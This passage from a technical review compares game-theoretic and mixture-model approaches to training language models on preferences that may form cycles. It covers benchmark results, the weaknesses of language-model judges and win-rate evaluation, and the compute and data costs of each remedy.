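| Starting model | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 54.35% | 45.63% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
| Several opponents | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |

The new method scored highest, with its clearest lead on Arena-Hard. However, SPPO scored below the starting model on that benchmark, so a game-theoretic objective does not guarantee improvement. The scores of the two existing game-theoretic methods, SPPO and INPO, differed more from each other than INPO's did from those of direct preference optimisation.

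Cycles are unlikely to explain these gains, because the training preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model. ArmoRM rates several qualities, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* notes that such models combine their ratings into a score, which keeps preferences transitive. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains arise because a group of past opponents makes training more stable.

They also trained three policies together, each with its own reward model, to imitate raters who disagree. These policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, they scored between 50.3% and 51.2%, below the version with one reward model. The rater groups were artificial, and the change also added two new reward models, so the AlpacaEval gains could come from better feedback as easily as from more varied feedback.

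### Letting the model improve its first answer

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, change the game so that the players take turns. A Leader answers the prompt, then a Follower sees that answer and tries to write one that people prefer. The Leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on.

In the population of four rankings, the Leader would always produce A, because A's only loss is by the smallest margin, and the Follower would produce C, which beats A. Asking for another improvement would produce B. At m = 0.5, users who can choose between the first two answers, A and C, get an average utility of 0.80, compared with 0.69 from two draws of the Nash policy. Offering A and B would give them 0.925, but the Follower doesn't respond to A with B because it learns to beat the first answer rather than to find an answer for the people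 the first one disappointed.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, using a preference model fitted to HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 human-rated dialogues. Nash-MD beat RLOO, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, in 60.7% of comparisons. The Leader and the Nash policy were effectively tied, with the Leader winning 50.3%. The Follower's answer beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time and the Nash policy's 59.4%.

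The preference model that provided the training feedback also judged these results, so they do not show that people would agree with its judgments. The methods were also tuned unequally. If the researchers tried every combination of settings they list, they had 9 versions of RLOO to choose from, 27 of their own method and 45 of Nash-MD.

The Follower also has the advantage of a second attempt, but that isn't enough by itself. When asked to improve its own answer, the RLOO-trained model produced a new answer that won only 40.3% of comparisons with the old one, and the Nash-MD model's new answer won 49.3%. Training a model to revise answers clearly helped, but such training could help whether or not preferences form cycles.

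In a larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with feedback from a 70-billion-parameter judge. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for first answers and 44.6% for second answers. Another group's model, trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation, scored 33.4%. Without the length correction, that model scored 40.2%, while the Leader's first answers scored only 25.6%. The two models learned from different feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the game.

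The second answers followed explicit instructions less reliably. On IFEval, which automatically checks requirements such as word limits, accuracy was 67.5% for the starting model, 71.7% for the Leader and 61.9% for the Follower. A judge can therefore prefer an answer that does less of what the user asked.

### What the win rates can prove

Even a perfect Nash policy might not beat a reward-trained policy when preferences form a cycle. In the population of four rankings, the Nash policy only ties with a policy that always produces B, as it does with any response it sometimes produces.

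Therefore, if the judge shares the raters' preferences, a 60% win rate over a reward-trained policy can't come from mixing the three responses in the right proportions.

A Nash policy can win outright if the reward's top-ranked response is one the Nash policy would never produce. This happened in the earlier five-rater example, which had no cycle. The measured gains could therefore come from correcting a poorly fitting reward. They could also come from a better preference model, a weaker penalty or more careful tuning.

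A more direct test would be to train a new rival against each finished policy and measure how often the rival wins. If the Nash policy's advantage comes from handling cycles, it should be harder to beat, especially on prompts where no response beats all the others. None of the language-model results above separates those prompts from the rest.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are poorly suited to this question because they compare every model with a fixed set of answers. The best policy for such a test picks the response most likely to beat the fixed answer, so a single score per response is enough to find it. A Nash policy maximizes its worst-case win rate across all rivals, so it may win less often against the fixed answers than a policy optimized to beat them.

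Another problem is that the judges are language models. If a model always makes the same choice between two answers, a 60% win rate means that it preferred one policy's answers on 60% of prompts, not that 60% of people preferred them on any given prompt. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes checks of GPT judges against human ratings, but a judge could agree with most people and still provide no information about what the minority prefers. The other studies likewise use PaLM 2 Large or GPT-5-mini in place of a varied public.

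### Tests with groups of raters

The mixture experiments described earlier can measure what happens to each group, usually because the researchers created the groups. GPT-4 simulated the raters in MaxMin-RLHF, and some of MiCRo's groups were criteria rather than people. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated countries and personalities, and the types they discovered did nearly as well as the true country labels. In all these tests, the size of any benefit depends on how different the researchers made the groups.

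Evidence from real people is less encouraging. PAL worked well on simulated personas, but extra prototypes barely helped it predict real raters' choices between summaries. This result gives little reason to expect that adding types will improve predictions on developers' existing datasets. Aouad and colleagues based their simulated people on real survey answers but measured accuracy only for the average person.

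### Comparing the remedies on the same raters

None of the game-theoretic experiments above trains a mixture reward model on the same data. The version of Wu and colleagues' method with three reward models comes closest, but it starts with separate reward models instead of learning types from raters' choices. Comparing its scores with PAL's accuracy would not show which remedy is better, because the studies use different data and measure different things.

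A shared test would need a record of each rater's identity and enough raters judging the same responses to find real cycles. Both methods would also need equally capable models, equally fresh comparisons and the same amount of tuning. The developer could then train both a Nash policy and a mixture, and ask new people from each group to judge the results.

Which method does better could still depend on the measure used. If everyone has to share one policy and the pooled percentages are correct, an exact Nash policy can never lose a head-to-head vote. The mixture has an advantage if it can give each user their own policy. In the population of four rankings, giving every rater their favourite would beat the Nash policy in 82% of comparisons. That figure assumes the developer can identify every user's type, so a fair test should include the mistakes made and questions asked in identifying it.

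### What each remedy costs

Game-theoretic training needs opponents and a judge to compare the answers. Swamy and colleagues point out that with language models, the developer has to sample at least two responses to every prompt to score either one. Nash-MD's opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model, so both have to run for each word or word fragment of its answer. Wu and colleagues' method also needs probabilities from several past versions of the policy. Pásztor and colleagues save memory by using one network as both Leader and Follower, with different instructions for each, but the Follower still has to read the Leader's answer and generate another.

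Using people as judges throughout training would be expensive. The small Stackelberg experiment ran for 1,000 steps with 32 examples per step, so even one comparison per example would require 32,000 judgements, almost three times the number of dialogues in HelpSteer2. The language-model experiments above use an automated judge instead, which reduces the cost but transfers the judge's biases to the policy.

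The vector models don't need to run a judge on every pair, and the hybrid needs only one more number per response than a general preference model of the same size. A model can therefore represent cycles without making scoring much slower.

A mixture mainly adds demands on data and storage. The developer has to link several comparisons to each rater, which most anonymous datasets do not allow, and must keep those records secure because they describe individuals' tastes. The model also has less data from which to learn each type's preferences. If a type made up 15% of the raters in the summarisation study, about 14,000 of the 92,820 comparisons would come from its members.

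Separate policies take more memory too. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so four complete copies need 64. Reward models can use less memory if they share most of a network and have separate final layers, as the ranking and cyclic parts of the hybrid do. A developer can therefore reduce the computing a mixture needs through better design, but if nobody recorded which rater made each comparison, more computing won't recover that information.
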